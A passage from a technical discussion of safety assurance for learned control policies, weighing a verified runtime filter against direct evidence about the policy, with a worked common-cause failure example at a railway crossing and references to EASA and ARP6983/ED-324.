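One view is that safety requires none of this work on the policy. If a verified filter checks every action, the policy can propose anything, and developers can retrain it freely. The filter is often ordinary code that engineers can examine with established methods. F3269 rests on this reasoning. EASA takes a similar approach to AI tools that organisations use in their own work. Such a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but this exemption does not cover functions on board an aircraft.

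EASA's proposed rules and the ARP6983 / ED-324 draft instead require evidence about the learned part itself and limit how critical its function may be. One reason to agree is that a filter protects only against hazards that someone has written down as a limit. In the signal example, no filter prevents a pattern of changes that makes drivers brake hard. A filter's guarantee also depends on assumptions about sensors, brakes and neighbours, as in the connected-car example.

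To compare the two views, suppose the policy at the railway crossing proposes a dangerous green once in 1,000 hours, and the joint check misses one such proposal in 10,000. If these events are independent, a dangerous green gets through once in 10 million hours, an impressive result for an untested policy. But suppose one dangerous proposal in 100 happens because the detector at B reads too low. The check uses the same detector, so it approves all of these. A dangerous green then gets through about once in 100,000 hours, a hundred times as often, and verifying the check further would make almost no difference.

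It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each hazard what the safety claim should rest on. For conflicting greens, it can rest entirely on the controller and the conflict monitor, because they do not rely on anything the policy uses. For the queue on the crossing, it can rest entirely on the check only if the check has its own detector. For hard braking, the claim rests on tests of the policy, and the city should give the policy no more authority than those tests support.
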